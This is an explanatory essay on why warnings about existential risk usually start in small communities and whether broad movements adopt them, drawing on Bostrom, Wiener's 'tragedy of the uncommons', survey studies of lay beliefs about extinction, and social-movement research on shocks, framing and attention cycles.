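# Will Broad Movements Take Up Existential Risk, and Why Do Small Communities Raise It First?

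## What would it mean for a broad movement to take up existential risk?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Stories about the end of the world are ancient, but the idea that humans might simply die out, by accident or by their own doing, is only about three centuries old. Organised efforts to prevent it mostly date from the atomic bomb, and many of them began small. Physicists who had worked on the bomb warned about nuclear war, and astronomers warned about asteroids. Around the turn of this century, transhumanists, who hope to use technology to surpass human biological limits, and rationalists, an internet community devoted to better reasoning, began warning about artificial intelligence. Large movements have sometimes taken up such warnings and sometimes ignored them.

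Why do warnings about existential risk so often start with a few people, and should we expect large movements to adopt them? The answers depend on how the terms are defined, and loose definitions can let people reach whichever answer they prefer.

### Which risks count

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. The bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) included futures in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, or reaches it in a form too flawed to repair. A stable world regime that permanently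 blocked all further progress could qualify, even with billions of people alive.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm from which humanity might still recover. By the rough threshold of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, an earthquake that killed 10,000 people would be too small to count, but an influenza pandemic that killed 10 million would count even if some region escaped it entirely. By contrast, an asteroid 10 to 15 kilometres across, like the one that scientists link to the end of the dinosaurs, could leave nobody to recover. Bostrom treated an all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union as an existential risk, and a smaller nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as something less.

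The US Congress used a narrower definition in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which limited "existential risk" to human extinction (Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). That definition would exclude the permanent world regime.

Bostrom's 2013 paper explains why the two kinds of risk should be separated with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was greater because only the second destroys everything that might have come later.

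That difference makes it harder to say what a movement has taken up. Bostrom thought the peace, environmental and human-rights movements might come to share a general concern about existential risk. In a footnote, however, he suspected that many Cold War peace activists who spoke of a war that would end all human life might have cared about as much if they had been sure that some people would survive. A march against nuclear weapons is evidence that people feared nuclear war, but it is evidence of concern about extinction only if the prospect of extinction affected who came or what they asked for.

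### Five steps of uptake

A small community here means a network of at most several thousand people, bound by shared ideas or expertise, that organises around a concern most people do not share. A broad movement is a large and lasting collective effort, political, religious or cultural, whose members mostly joined for reasons other than existential risk. A trade union or church that demanded action against human extinction would therefore be an example of a broad movement taking up the concern. A club of people worried about extinction that grew to a million members would also be a success, but it would not count as a broad movement because its members joined over existential risk.

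Uptake also comes in degrees. A public or a movement can go some of the way and stop.

| Step | What it means | An observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | People have heard of the danger | Poll respondents recognise it; it turns up in ordinary talk |
| Agreement | They think the danger is real | A "yes" to a poll question |
| Priority | It weighs more with them than rival issues | A high place when pollsters ask people to rank issues |
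| Organised demand | They act together to ask for something | A demonstration, a petition, a strike |
| Lasting commitment | They keep at it after the news has moved on | A party platform or budget line that outlives its first sponsors |

Priority is a matter of salience, meaning how much an issue weighs with people compared with other issues. Salience is easy to confuse with agreement, which is often all that polls measure. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that in October 2026 almost three in four Americans feared that AI could threaten human survival, and more than 90 percent thought it very or somewhat important to set up guardrails. These answers show wide agreement, but people can call guardrails important without giving anything up, so we can't tell whether they would put AI ahead of rent or health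 care.

Awareness can be vaguer still. In *The internet's latest obsession*, Walker (2026) described a wave of viral posts urging people to stock up on food and water, which drew enough attention that an interviewer asked President Trump about it. Michael Mills, a University of Kent researcher who has studied doomsday preppers for more than a decade, told Walker that the mood was mostly a reaction to uncertainty and often had no particular catastrophe behind it. People who feel this way buy things like generators, and they could be as frightened as any protester without asking the government to do anything.

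The steps also do not have to come in order. The 2022 Act passed with support from both parties, though no mass movement had campaigned for it. It required the Department of Homeland Security to organise an expert study of both kinds of risk, which the department published in 2024. A state can commit itself to some extent while the public is barely aware of the subject, which is one reason to distinguish government action from uptake by a movement.

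### Two claims that often travel together

The claim that broad movements seldom adopt distant catastrophic risks is independent of the claim that small communities raise those risks first, although together they make an appealing story about a far-sighted few and a majority that ignores them. Small communities could always be first to raise a risk even if large movements always took it up later. Movements could also ignore every warning when the warnings came from ministries, insurers or established churches instead of small communities.

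Nearly every idea starts with a handful of people, so the second claim, that small communities raise existential risk first, cannot fail in its weakest form. It becomes interesting only if a network organised around the danger acted before governments and mass organisations did. Individuals may also imagine a danger before any community forms around it. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, trace the first naturalistic accounts of human extinction to artists and writers of speculative fiction. A growing range of scientists took up the worry as technology advanced through the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and a group of transhumanists drew the separate concerns together only at the start of the twenty-first. The claim worth testing is therefore that small communities are the first to organise against a danger, whoever first imagined it.

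### Haven't religious movements done this already?

The Millerites are evidence that a mass movement can care about the end of the world. William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 1843. Followers later settled on 22 October 1844. In a defence of the movement written in 1845, Miller estimated that there had been some 50,000 believers, in a country of about 17 million people; other estimates are much higher. Some farmers among them left their crops in the fields. When Christ did not return, most believers drifted away, but one group organised in 1863 as the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members. If the end of the world is the concern, the Millerites and their successors appear to have gone through all five steps.

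The belief is still common. Diamant (2022), in *About four-in-ten U.S. adults …*, reported a Pew Research Center survey of 10,156 American adults in which 39 percent believed that the end times had already begun and 58 percent did not. Neiheisel and Djupe (2026), in *Why is JD Vance Talking about the End Times?*, used a narrower question, about whether "the prophesied End Times" are now beginning, and found that 33 percent agreed in 2021 and 29 percent in 2023. The University of British Columbia's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports a study by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues in which nearly a third of 1,409 Americans expected the world to end within their lifetime.

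In *X-Risk*, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan argues that apocalypse and extinction are close to opposites. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, a podcast's written guide to the argument, explains the contrast. A religious apocalypse happens for a reason and delivers a moral judgement. The word comes from a root meaning "unveiling". Conscious life usually continues elsewhere, in a better place. Extinction has no purpose and delivers no moral judgement. It would probably be an avoidable accident, and the rest of the universe would carry on without us. Moynihan thinks people could hardly conceive of extinction until the Enlightenment, because they assumed that God or nature would never let everything of value disappear. Beard and Hobson similarly say that older catastrophe stories always came with a promise of salvation or renewal.

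There is some evidence that the distinction affects what people want done. Billet told DW, the German broadcaster, that people who believe they have a part to play in the apocalypse, with a utopia to follow, can tolerate threats that distress others. Barker and Bearce (2013), in *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, found that Americans who believe in Christian end-times theology were less likely than others to support policies against global warming. They explain the gap by time horizons, since a person who expects history to end soon has less reason to make sacrifices for the long-term future. Belief in the Second Coming lowered by more than 12 percent the probability of strongly agreeing that the government should act, a figure quoted in Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?*. The belief may not be the cause, because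 it is correlated with party (45 percent of Republicans and 33 percent of Democrats in the Pew survey thought they were living in the end times), and the effects of the two are hard to separate.

The Millerites did not avoid thinking about the end of the world, but they did not try to prevent it either. They expected it within a few years and looked forward to what would come after. Moynihan's distinction therefore answers the counterexample, because a movement that awaits a promised end has not taken up a distant and preventable risk of extinction. But the Millerites are still a difficulty for the view that the subject is just too large or too gloomy for a mass audience, since tens of thousands of people reorganised their lives around the end of the world when they were given a date for it and a place in what followed.

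The line is also less clear in practice. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom allows that people may once have been reasonable, given their evidence, to believe in divine doom and to think that prayer or repentance could avert it. On that view, some penitents were trying to reduce a risk, but with bad information. Neiheisel and Djupe argue that since the late 1970s the rival Christian timetables have merged in the public mind into a general apocalypticism, held by people who care little about doctrinal details. A survey respondent who says the end is near may therefore have no settled view on whether anything follows it.

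### The warnings nobody remembers

Miller is remembered partly because a church of millions grew out of his failed prophecy. Most prophets leave less behind, as do most people who give secular warnings. We remember the small groups whose warnings spread or proved right, which makes small groups in general look more influential and accurate than they were.

Suppose a hundred small groups each warn of a different mortal danger, and five of the dangers are real. A century later, people remember those five, all first raised by small groups, so small groups look like an excellent alarm system. Yet someone who had picked a group at random and believed it would have had a 95% chance of being wrong. The claim that small communities come first is about the share of real dangers they spotted first, but a movement deciding whether to listen needs to know the share of their warnings that were sound.

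Written history can have the same bias. Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, points out that the word "eugenics" never appears in the 424 pages of Moynihan's book, although British eugenicists between the wars repeatedly warned that humanity would decay or destroy itself unless it controlled its own breeding. Harper considers the omission deliberate. Whatever the reason, a reader who used the book as a list of cases would count too few bad warnings. A fair list would also include the 1960 scientific paper that forecast the world would end on 13 November 2026, which *Mark Your Calendars* (Charles, 2026) revisited eleven days before that date.

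Warnings of extinction are hard to score. If one comes true, nobody is left to record it, so the surviving record can contain only warnings that were mistaken, premature, successfully heeded or still open. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom makes the related point that our survival so far is weak evidence of safety, since we could only find ourselves on a planet that had been lucky. A mistaken warning may also have been worth making. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory, ordered a study. Ignition turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk because people have to act on what they know at the time.

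Forgetting biases the claim about broad movements in the other direction. Dangers that no movement took up are the easiest to lose from the record, so the cases that come to mind probably overstate how often movements respond. A fair count would list warnings from the journals, pamphlets and society minutes of the time before checking what became of each. Nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and AI are the cases with good records, and they can help us learn how movements take up a risk. But all four are warnings that lasted, which makes them a poor basis for estimating how often this happens.

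## Why might most people pass over a distant catastrophe?

Nobody can yet count how often large movements take up a distant catastrophe, but there are theories about why they might not. The best known comes from Jonathan Wiener, who teaches law and environmental policy at Duke University. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), he argued that people misperceive and mismanage rare catastrophes for reasons that do not apply to more familiar shared problems.

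### No memory to learn from

The title plays on the tragedy of the commons, an idea that the biologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968. Each fisherman on a lake gains by catching one more fish, but if they all do it the fish run out. In practice people often avoid this by learning from experience. As catches shrink and prices rise, the fishermen agree on limits and punish cheats before the lake is empty. People can't learn this way from an "uncommons" risk, because they may not get another chance after the first full-scale catastrophe.

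Wiener had already used the phrase in a 2005 review of two books, Jared Diamond's *Collapse* and Richard Posner's *Catastrophe*. Diamond wrote about societies that used up their forests and soil. Posner, a federal appeals judge, wrote mainly about asteroid strikes, abrupt climate change, an attack with an engineered germ, and a particle accelerator accident that would turn the Earth into a small lump of exotic matter. Parson (2007) wrote in *The Big One* that the worst cases of these four could end advanced civilisation "or worse". Posner did not count the influenza of 1918, which killed 20 to 40 million people, as a true catastrophe. People can notice timber getting scarce over decades, but Posner's disasters might strike without warning. Diamond assumed that an asteroid collision was beyond human control, and Wiener thought this confirmed Posner's complaint that people are disinclined to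 take such risks seriously.

The psychological side of Wiener's argument begins with what he calls unavailability. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic, and nobody can remember a human extinction. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) compares asteroids with plane crashes. By a 1994 estimate, the average American was about equally likely to die from either, since an asteroid strike is very rare but could kill almost everyone. People see plane crashes as the greater threat because they hear about one every so often. A long period without a disaster can make people even less concerned about a risk. After many successful flights, NASA officials became more relaxed about small flaws in the space shuttle, until the Challenger disaster.

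Wiener's second reason is mass numbing, meaning that people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of dead. Someone who grieves over one drowned child does not grieve a billion times as much over a billion drowned children.

The third reason is underdeterrence. Laws discourage dangerous behaviour partly because victims can sue and the state can punish. Neither threat works against someone who might kill everybody. Making programmers, operators and companies share the liability does little good, as the law professor Gabriel Weil wrote in a forum comment about AI, when "no one is alive to sue or be sued". Deterrence is also too weak for disasters far smaller than extinction. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss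 is $1 million a year. That gives it a financial reason to spend up to $1 million a year on safety, when society would want it to spend far more. This argument applies only to dangers that people create, not to natural ones such as asteroids.

For these reasons, Wiener predicted that experts would worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, according to *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk of a lecture he gave at the Cambridge centre. Experts can reason from craters, models and probabilities, while most people depend on memory and the news. With familiar dangers, the public is often more worried than the experts. In the late 1980s, for instance, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that ordinary people worried more than its experts did about hazardous waste, which had been in the news for years.

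### A tenth of a cent

Even people who judged the danger accurately might do nothing about it. Safety from extinction is a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups tend to provide too little of such goods, because each member can enjoy them without contributing. Bostrom applied the same reasoning to existential risk.

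Suppose an evening's work by one citizen would cut the risk of human extinction by 1 in 10 billion. Economists value small reductions in the risk of death by what people would pay for them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which values a life at $10 million. The citizen's own benefit from the evening's work is then $10 million divided by 10 billion, or a tenth of a cent. The benefit to all 8 billion people alive is $8 million.

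| Who benefits | Number of people | Value of the evening's effort |
|---|---|---|
| The citizen | 1 | $0.001 |
| Everyone in the United States | about 340 million | about $340,000 |
| Everyone alive | 8 billion | $8 million |
| Future people, on Bostrom's low estimate | 10 million billion | $10 trillion |

If the citizen values the evening at $100, giving it up brings humanity a benefit worth $8 million, but the citizen's own share is worth a tenth of a cent. A purely self-interested person therefore stays at home, as does everyone else who reasons the same way, even though they have all judged the probabilities correctly and care about their own lives.

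Countries face a milder version of the same problem. A US government that counted only benefits to Americans would refuse to spend $1 million on this reduction, though the world would gain $8 million from it. Bostrom points out that even a world government would capture only a small fraction of the value, since most of it would go to people who do not exist yet. He says they would pay "astronomical sums" for a little more effort now, but they cannot pay or vote. Rendall thinks countries that rely on nuclear deterrence take advantage of this. They get status and perhaps protection from conventional war straight away, while much of the expected damage falls on later generations, so each generation can benefit overall until nuclear war breaks out.

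Some philosophers reject the last row of the table because they hold that a person who is never born loses nothing. They would not count the $10 trillion. The free-rider problem remains without it, because the living alone would gain 8 billion times as much as the citizen.

The argument also holds if a life is valued much lower. In *Catastrophe*, Posner used $50,000, when the US government was using about $7 million in health regulation. His premise was that people would pay almost nothing to avoid very unlikely events. He assumed 6 billion people alive and, arbitrarily, another 6 billion in the future, which put the loss of humanity at $600 trillion. Wiener noted that economic theory does not support such a low value, but Posner wanted to show that precautions could be worthwhile even if one conceded most of the public's indifference. At $50,000 a life, the evening's effort would still be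 worth $40,000 to the people now alive.

The 1 in 10 billion is the weakest number in the example, because nobody knows how much a letter to a legislator reduces the risk of extinction. The effect could be zero or harmful. Wiener raised a related problem with Posner's approach. The number of imaginable disasters grows without limit as we consider less likely ones, and a society can't prepare for all of them. Some precautions also create dangers. An attempt to deflect an asteroid, for example, might break it into many pieces that are more likely to hit us. A citizen may therefore have a decent reason to ignore a warning, particularly if dozens of groups are issuing rival ones.

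### Why prevention wins few votes

Voters could in principle solve the free-rider problem by electing politicians who tax everyone for protection, but politicians have little incentive to provide it. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist who teaches a course on the end of the world, says voters may reward leaders for responding to a crisis but almost never for preventing one, because they rarely think about what would have happened otherwise.

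Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. Over a four-year term, it has a 96 percent chance of not happening. If the government takes costly measures that halve the risk, that chance rises to 98 percent. Either way, voters will almost certainly see no catastrophe, but the government that acted will have spent more of their money. Yet at 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one such catastrophe in a century is about 63 percent.

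Drezner gives no data, but the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found this pattern in US elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, although the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. These disasters were floods and storms, which happen often enough for voters to learn about them. Voters are probably no better at rewarding protection from something that has never happened.

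Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people involved in governing AI and biotechnology, including civil servants from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Several thought that governments would adopt better systems only after a sizable disaster. The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts, so we can't infer how common this opinion is, but it came up across different institutions and technologies. Bostrom objects to waiting because a reactive approach fails when there is "no opportunity to learn from failure".

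### Do people think extinction is uniquely bad?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a version of Parfit's guess that most people think the first 99 percent of deaths matter more than the last 1 percent. They asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 percent to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. Those who chose the last two judged extinction to be uniquely bad.

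The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British and 855 American participants to one of five versions of the question. They also gave two of the versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. They found most of the 71 through effective altruism (a movement devoted to doing good as efficiently as possible) and social media groups about extinction. The table shows the share of each group who judged extinction uniquely bad.

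| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential-risk advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| People die, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

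The zebra and sterility versions suggest that sympathy for the victims distracts people from the loss of the species. When the dead are animals, or nobody dies, more people notice that extinction is permanent, although the sterility result was not statistically significant in the American sample. The reminder, which said only that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad.

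The utopia version had the largest effect, but besides making the future vivid, it promised a world without war, crime or sadness, which gives people more to lose. The plain reminder is a better test of whether people had simply forgotten the future. Even after reading it, half the British participants and three in five Americans thought the first 80 percent mattered more. Schubert and colleagues suggest that more careful thought might lead more people to see extinction as uniquely bad, and participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to see it that way. Still, someone can care mainly about the deaths of living people without having miscalculated.

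The gap between 23 percent and 86 percent is the clearest evidence here that people who work on existential risk differ from everyone else, though the second figure comes from only 28 advocates. This difference probably affects which dangers people choose to act on more than whether they act at all. Someone who thinks that losing 80 percent of humanity is nearly as bad as losing everyone has an excellent reason to march against nuclear war, but less reason to favour a cause that reduces only the risk of total extinction over one that saves more people sooner.

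### Numbness and dread

Most of the evidence for mass numbing comes from small hypothetical choices. In one experiment Rendall cites, people judged a war that killed eight times as many as another to be only about twice as large. In a well-known survey about birds drowning in oil ponds, people offered an average of about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Economists call this scope insensitivity. But many surveys of this kind find that people offer more for a larger benefit, though the increase is often less than proportional.

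In a related and much-cited study, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 2007 that people gave more to a single identified child than to a cause described with statistics about millions. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with about 1,000 people and hypothetical donations, they found no such effect. Numbness to large numbers is a separate idea and may still be real, but the failed replication is a reason to be careful about basing a theory of politics on laboratory studies of charity.

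There is also good evidence that people exaggerate some risks. Psychologists in the 1970s found that people overestimated rare causes of death, such as tornadoes and botulism, and underestimated common ones, such as stroke and diabetes. Slovic and others have shown that dread makes a risk seem larger, and Wiener cited this research against Posner in his 2005 review. If people exaggerate rare and frightening dangers, we would expect them to be very afraid of human extinction.

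The two findings are easier to reconcile if having an image of a risk matters more than how rare it is. Tornadoes kill few people but appear on television every spring. Relying on memory leads people to overestimate the risk of a tornado, and would lead them to underestimate the risk of an engineered plague that nobody has seen. A film, a test explosion or enough repetition (an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it) could supply the missing image. This explanation fits Wiener's theory, perhaps too conveniently. A theory that can explain both panic and indifference needs a way to identify in advance which risks have strong images.

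### Likely, but not urgent

A recent survey directly tests Wiener's prediction about experts. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans and Chinese how likely humanity was to die out within about a century. The median answer was 5 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China. An earlier survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk had a median of 6 percent. Ordinary people therefore thought extinction was about as likely as the experts did, even though the experts had chosen to study it.

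These numbers are uncertain. In an older survey, only 3.1 percent of respondents expected extinction within 100 years. Coleman and colleagues also found that a 10- to 15-minute lesson in expected value (multiplying the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be) cut the median estimate from 12 percent to 5 percent. People probably don't base their votes on an estimate that falls by more than half after a short lesson.

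People gave extinction less priority when they had to rank it against other issues. In one of the surveys, 63 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when 251 others ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. The median American said extinction would need to be 30 percent likely this century to be the top priority.

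Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. They asked half of 1,000 Americans how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would need to be before preventing it became the top priority, and then asked the same about the whole world. The median threshold for human extinction fell from 20 percent to 9.5 percent, but this half gave extinction no more weight against health care, education and other issues than the other half did. Teaching people about expected value did not raise its priority either.

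The researchers suggest that such priorities may be relatively fixed. However, I expect them to depend at least somewhat on the survey, since the untreated group leaned slightly towards extinction prevention in one experiment and slightly against it in the other.

Surveys also found that people could think nuclear war likely without making it a priority. At the University of New Hampshire in the 1980s, 44 percent of students in one study thought nuclear war before 2000 was at least as likely as not, and 88 percent did not expect or want to survive it. More than half were involved in social and political causes, but only 12 percent in anything directly related to the nuclear arms race. When other researchers asked Americans why they had not named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, the most common explanation was that it was in the distant future, while unemployment and inflation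 were current problems. In 2018, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack during their lifetimes at close to 50 percent, but no mass movement followed. Rendall adds that people may have a "finite pool of worry", so that concern about one danger displaces concern about another.

People may also doubt that they can help individually. In Coleman and colleagues' surveys, 92 percent of respondents thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. They rated governments' ability to make a meaningful difference at 5.8 out of 7, companies' at 4.9, social movements' at 4.0 and ordinary citizens' at 3.0. These ratings are roughly what one would expect from the tenth-of-a-cent calculation, though people could reach the same answer without any calculation.

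### What the theory can still predict

If people acted only from self-interest, the public-goods argument would imply that few of them vote, since a single vote almost never decides a national election. Yet more than 150 million Americans voted in 2024. Large publics have also obtained expensive protections that benefit everyone. Wiener cites the US Clean Air Act and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals destroying the ozone layer. He says that either Olson's theory is wrong or these policies were favours to special interests. A third possibility is that people sometimes act from duty, anger or loyalty, and that the theory describes an obstacle that movements can overcome.

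On that reading, the theory makes predictions that could turn out wrong. A danger should rise in the public's priorities when something gives people a memory of it, such as a near miss or a smaller disaster of the same kind. Bostrom thought that a major catastrophe short of an existential one might boost the cause, though he called this the worst possible way to concentrate our minds. Concern should then fade during quiet years, even if the risk stays the same. Dangers that also hurt people today should attract movements sooner than dangers whose harm would all come from one future event. Smog, for example, was something city dwellers could smell long before they had a law against it. A large and lasting movement against a danger with no precedent and no present victims would be strong evidence against the theory.

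The theory is much worse at explaining who acts first. An astronomer who reduces the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 billion gets the same tenth of a cent as a taxi driver would. Knowing more about asteroids may make the astronomer more worried, but it does not increase the personal reward. To explain why some people spend years on such work, we need to look at their jobs, their friends and what they think is worth saving.

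## What does a mass movement need from a cause?

Most people join a march without first working out what it is worth to them. They join because something alarming happens near their home, a friend takes them along, or their church or union takes up the issue. Sociologists have argued since the 1970s about which of these reasons matters most. Their answers help explain why it is much easier to organise against a chemical plant than against human extinction.

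### When trouble arrives overnight

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down and released radioactive gas. The health effects were not serious, but more than 100,000 people fled their homes, and a later protest rally in New York City drew over 200,000, according to Missouri Western State University's *Walter Cronkite* (2016). The sociologist Edward Walsh reported in 1981 that protest against nuclear energy rose strongly near the plant after the accident. He called this kind of cause a suddenly imposed grievance. Within days, people near the plant had a complaint and knew which company to complain to.

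Other sociologists doubted that grievances explained much. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, assumed that every society has enough discontent to fill a movement, but that the money and organisation available to use it vary. One of their examples was the American pensioners who lobbied for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for the elderly. The pensioners needed help with medical bills, but it was a lobbying group set up by the trade unions that organised them, and only after the bill was before Congress.

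The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 allows a rough test because it alarmed many countries at once. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak used newspaper reports to count anti-nuclear protests in four of them. Protest surged in West Germany and grew more modestly in Switzerland. France had a few more protests but hardly more protesters, and in the Netherlands only a few dozen people came to the rallies. They attributed the differences largely to what was already going on in each country. Less than a month before the accident, 80,000 people had demonstrated against a planned reprocessing plant in Bavaria. The Dutch movement had mostly broken up after losing a campaign in 1981, and after the accident the Dutch government quickly postponed a decision on two new power stations, which left protesters without a target.

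The shock was not quite the same in all four countries, since average radiation doses were higher in West Germany and Switzerland, the two with more protest. But nobody could see or feel the radiation, so people depended on officials to tell them how worried to be. On the German side of one bridge over the Rhine, children had to stay off the grass and people left lettuces uneaten, while French officials on the other side declared very similar lettuces harmless.

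A shock can also recruit people who live far from the harm. The sociologist James Jasper used the term moral shock for an event or piece of information that outrages people enough to make them look for a way to act, even if they know nobody in the movement. Jasper and Jane Poulsen surveyed protesters and found that fewer animal rights activists than anti-nuclear activists credited family, friends or earlier activism for their involvement. Pictures of suffering animals could reach people with no ties to the movement. Wrenn (2013) points out in *Resonance of Moral Shocks in Abolitionist Animal Rights Advocacy* that the effectiveness of moral shocks is disputed. Wrenn's later study, *Shocked or Satiated?*, concluded that violent images traumatised experienced activists instead of motivating them.

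Human extinction is a poor source of either kind of shock, because it would leave nobody to protest and there are no pictures of it. A smaller accident of the same type could supply both, but the Chernobyl comparison suggests that it would produce a large movement mainly where campaigners were already active. Walsh similarly wrote that groups form more easily when "an organized protest ideology is already available". Argonne National Laboratory (1985) quoted this remark in connection with opposition to radioactive waste.

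### A culprit, a remedy and a reason to turn up

Campaigners also have to persuade people that a shocking event means something. They do this with a frame, which is a movement's account of what is wrong, who is responsible and what should be done. The sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford divided the work of building a frame into three tasks: diagnosis, remedy and motive (Benford and Snow, 2000, *Framing Processes and Social Movements*). Suppose a factory is dumping solvent in a river. The diagnosis is that the owner is saving money by poisoning the water. The remedy is a treatment works, or closure. The motive might be that children swim there and the council votes on Thursday.

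Extinction makes the diagnosis difficult because it has many possible causes. A movement against extinction in general would have to address threats as different as war, virus research and asteroids. People can disagree about who is to blame even for a single danger. Benford found that American disarmament groups in the 1980s quarrelled bitterly over whether the nuclear threat came mainly from moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated system of states, or one or both superpowers. Such disagreements also affect which remedies people will accept, since someone who blames capitalism will not be satisfied by a treaty on missiles.

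Benford also found that when disarmament activists stressed how severe and urgent the threat was, they felt less able to do anything about it. Because extinction is so severe, campaigners who describe it accurately may discourage the people they want to recruit. The disarmament activists overcame this problem by appealing to duty, arguing that people should act because it was right, whatever the odds of success. That may keep a committed group going, but it is a lot to expect of someone who has been to only one meeting.

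Campaigners can widen a frame, the way they present an issue, to attract groups that care about something else. The book chapter *Risk Movements Confront Existential Threats* (2019) connects pandemics and climate change with intensive animal farming. With this frame, an animal rights group could oppose a global danger while still campaigning against intensive farming. But Benford and Snow report that widening a frame has also caused disputes inside movements over ideological purity and territory.

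Most of the evidence for this comes from case studies, usually of movements that formed. Benford (1997) complained that systematic empirical research on framing was still missing more than two decades after the idea appeared. It is easy to conclude in hindsight that a successful movement's message suited its audience. The claim that a cause needs a diagnosis and a remedy seems safe, but we should be more doubtful of predictions about which message will catch on.

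### Supporters who do not benefit

McCarthy and Zald distinguished a movement's beneficiaries, who would gain directly from its success, from its conscience constituents, who give time or money without expecting to gain. White northerners who supported the civil rights movement in the American South were conscience constituents. Conscience constituents often have more to give, so a cause with poor beneficiaries can still pay for an office, a staff and a mailing list if it has wealthy sympathisers.

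Conscience constituents also bring problems. McCarthy and Zald called them "fickle" because they tend to have many interests and can move on to another cause without giving up anything they need. Donors who never meet other members are especially easy to lose. If an organisation has only conscience constituents, outsiders can question its right to speak for the people it wants to help.

Preventing extinction would benefit everyone alive, but each person's share of that benefit is so small that supporters are likely to behave like conscience constituents, people who back a movement without expecting to gain from it themselves. This helps explain how a cause can have well-paid staff and generous funders but no mass following, since donations reduce the pressure to recruit.

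### Attention runs out

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes how public attention to American domestic problems tends to rise and fall. At first, only experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are briefly confident that the problem can be solved. They gradually realise that a solution would be expensive and would take something away from them or from others who benefit from the present arrangement. Some get discouraged, others avoid the subject or get bored, and a newer problem draws the public's attention. The old problem then gets less attention, though interest in it occasionally revives.

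Downs thought this happened mainly to problems that most people do not suffer from, that arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that are not, or are no longer, exciting. Extinction risk has the first feature to an unusual degree, since nobody is suffering from extinction yet. Whether it has the second depends on the danger, since many people benefit from cheap energy but nobody profits from asteroids. The end of the world can be exciting in films, but television cannot show it every night as it once showed riots.

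The cycle can still leave lasting agencies behind. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea using 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In welfare policy they counted 7 such changes in the 1950s, 35 in the 1960s and 25 from 1970 to mid-1982. Where they could compare the years before and after a policy area's peak, activity was on average 66 percent higher afterwards. Reorganising an agency is a poor measure of how well it works, and government grew for many reasons in this period. Still, the results fit Downs's observation that agencies usually survive the enthusiasm that created them.

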